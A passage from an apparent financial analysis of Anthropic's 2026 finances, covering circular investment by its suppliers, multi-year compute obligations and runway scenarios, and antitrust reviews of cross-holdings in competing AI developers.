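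Some of those customers are also suppliers, since Microsoft and others buy Claude for their own products, so the revenue itself could be partly circular. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) cites a Reuters report that two customers provide almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Even if both were suppliers and had stopped buying, Anthropic would have had about $12.8 billion in revenue in the quarter, still well above its compute bill.

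Anthropic also still has most of the money investors have given it. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could have returned everything Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Google had invested by then and still had about $80 billion. The suppliers' money makes Anthropic financially safer and lets it sign larger contracts, but it does not currently pay for the chips.

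The charge that the money moves in a circle was much more accurate as late as mid-2025, when Anthropic still spent more on compute than its customers paid it, and investors, including Amazon and Google, had to cover the difference. Microsoft and Nvidia made their pledges shortly before customer payments overtook compute costs.

OpenAI has a weaker defense against the charge that the money moves in a circle. Global Rift cites reports that OpenAI used up $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.7 billion, and had signed about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a crisis at OpenAI would weaken three of Anthropic's backers even if Anthropic's customers kept paying.

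### What happens if growth stalls

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by about 77 percent from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue rose by about 47 percent, Sean reports. If both grew at these rates for another quarter, those costs would rise from 58 to about 70 cents per dollar of revenue.

Anthropic's contracts require its compute spending to keep growing. It must pay $451.6 billion of its $900.9 billion in obligations between October 2026 and the end of 2030. That averages $106 billion a year, compared with about $39 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, 2.7 times its current level.

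A rough calculation shows what would happen without that growth. Anthropic received about $117 billion after fees from the listing and the private placement, which brings its starting balance to about $249 billion. Its costs other than compute were about $7.7 billion in the third quarter, and the table assumes they stay at that level. Global Rift cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic could not cancel roughly 80 percent of the commitments in its draft prospectus, so the last row assumes it avoids paying a fifth of the bill.

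| October 2026 to December 2030 | Revenue stays at $17.0 billion a quarter | Revenue falls by a quarter and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cash and investments | $249 billion | $249 billion |
| Revenue | $289 billion | $217 billion |
| Costs other than compute | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| Left for compute | $408 billion | $336 billion |
| Payments due | $452 billion | $452 billion |
| Payments due after cancelling a fifth | $361 billion | $361 billion |

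If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could probably pay its bills through 2030 by cancelling what it could. It would then have less than $50 billion left, with about $449 billion still due by 2045. If revenue fell by a quarter, it would run short even after the cancellations.

Anthropic would surely respond before it ran out of cash. It could cut staff, borrow, sell more shares or raise prices, and it pays part of its current expenses in stock rather than cash. It also had $14.8 billion of unused credit. But if its revenue had stopped growing, it would get a much lower price for new shares, and Google could withhold its remaining money if Anthropic missed its revenue targets.

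The suppliers would struggle to help. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, and Amazon $42.4 billion more over twelve months, according to Global Rift. Of the three big cloud companies, only Microsoft had plenty of cash left after capital spending, with $18.6 billion for the quarter. Global Rift also cites an estimate by the bond investor PIMCO that the largest cloud companies will spend about 94 percent of their operating cash flow on capital projects in 2026 and 2027, up from 40 percent in 2023.

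A minimum-spend contract entitles a supplier to payment, but Zinner points out that it doesn't guarantee Anthropic will have the money. In a general slump, Microsoft would also struggle to rent the machines to other customers. Gibson cites a Bank of England warning that "circular arrangements", together with rising debt and secrecy, could make losses worse if AI disappoints.

How much Nvidia would suffer depends on its sales to everyone else. Its $10 billion purchase at the listing equals about eight days of revenue, based on its latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Losing the full $10 billion would hurt much less than a general fall in chip orders. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months, and its revenue in the last six of those months alone was $212 billion. Even if all $58.1 billion had come back as chip orders, well over 70 percent of Nvidia's sales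 over the nine months would have come from other sources.

### Stakes in competing developers

A separate objection is that a few companies now have interests in several competing AI developers. Microsoft owns about 25 percent of OpenAI, and Nvidia and Amazon have each put billions of dollars into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia also owns part of SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Alphabet owns shares in Anthropic and SpaceX and builds its own Gemini models.

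Such an investor might compete less hard. If Google won a contract that would have earned Anthropic $100 of profit, it would lose about $13 through its 13.4 percent stake. It would still have good reason to win the contract, though slightly less than if it had no stake. Microsoft, with an estimated 0.8 percent, would lose 80 cents. An investor could also learn one developer's plans and use them to help another, or favor one of them when chips are scarce.

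The FTC staff study of January 2025 dealt mostly with these last two dangers. The staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and developers could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it costly for a developer to change clouds, and give the cloud partner sensitive technical and business information that its competitors can't get. The staff did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

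The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Anthropic's earlier backers, Amazon and Google, under its merger rules and opened no full investigation. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership did not qualify for one, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small. The CMA did not settle how much influence Amazon had. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained full control.

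The US Justice Department came closer to breaking up Google's partnership with Anthropic. In November 2024, after winning a monopoly case over Google's search engine, it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped that request in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of new AI investments.

Anthropic's defenders have good evidence that no supplier controls the company. The investors have no votes, and Anthropic uses several clouds. Google can't vote out a director who prefers Amazon's chips, and Microsoft provides only about 5 percent of the compute Anthropic has committed to buy. Nvidia could not stop Amodei from campaigning against chip sales to China.

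But neither fact removes the other dangers. Nonvoting shares rise and fall in value like any others, so they give Google the same reason to compete a little less hard. A cloud company learns about Anthropic's business as a supplier, whatever kind of stock it owns. Having several clouds gives Anthropic bargaining power mainly over new contracts, not over the minimums it already owes.

The two UK decisions about Anthropic would also be harder to reach on the same grounds today. The company's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its UK turnover is almost certainly far above £70 million. Google has invested roughly $30 billion more since the CMA looked at its stake.
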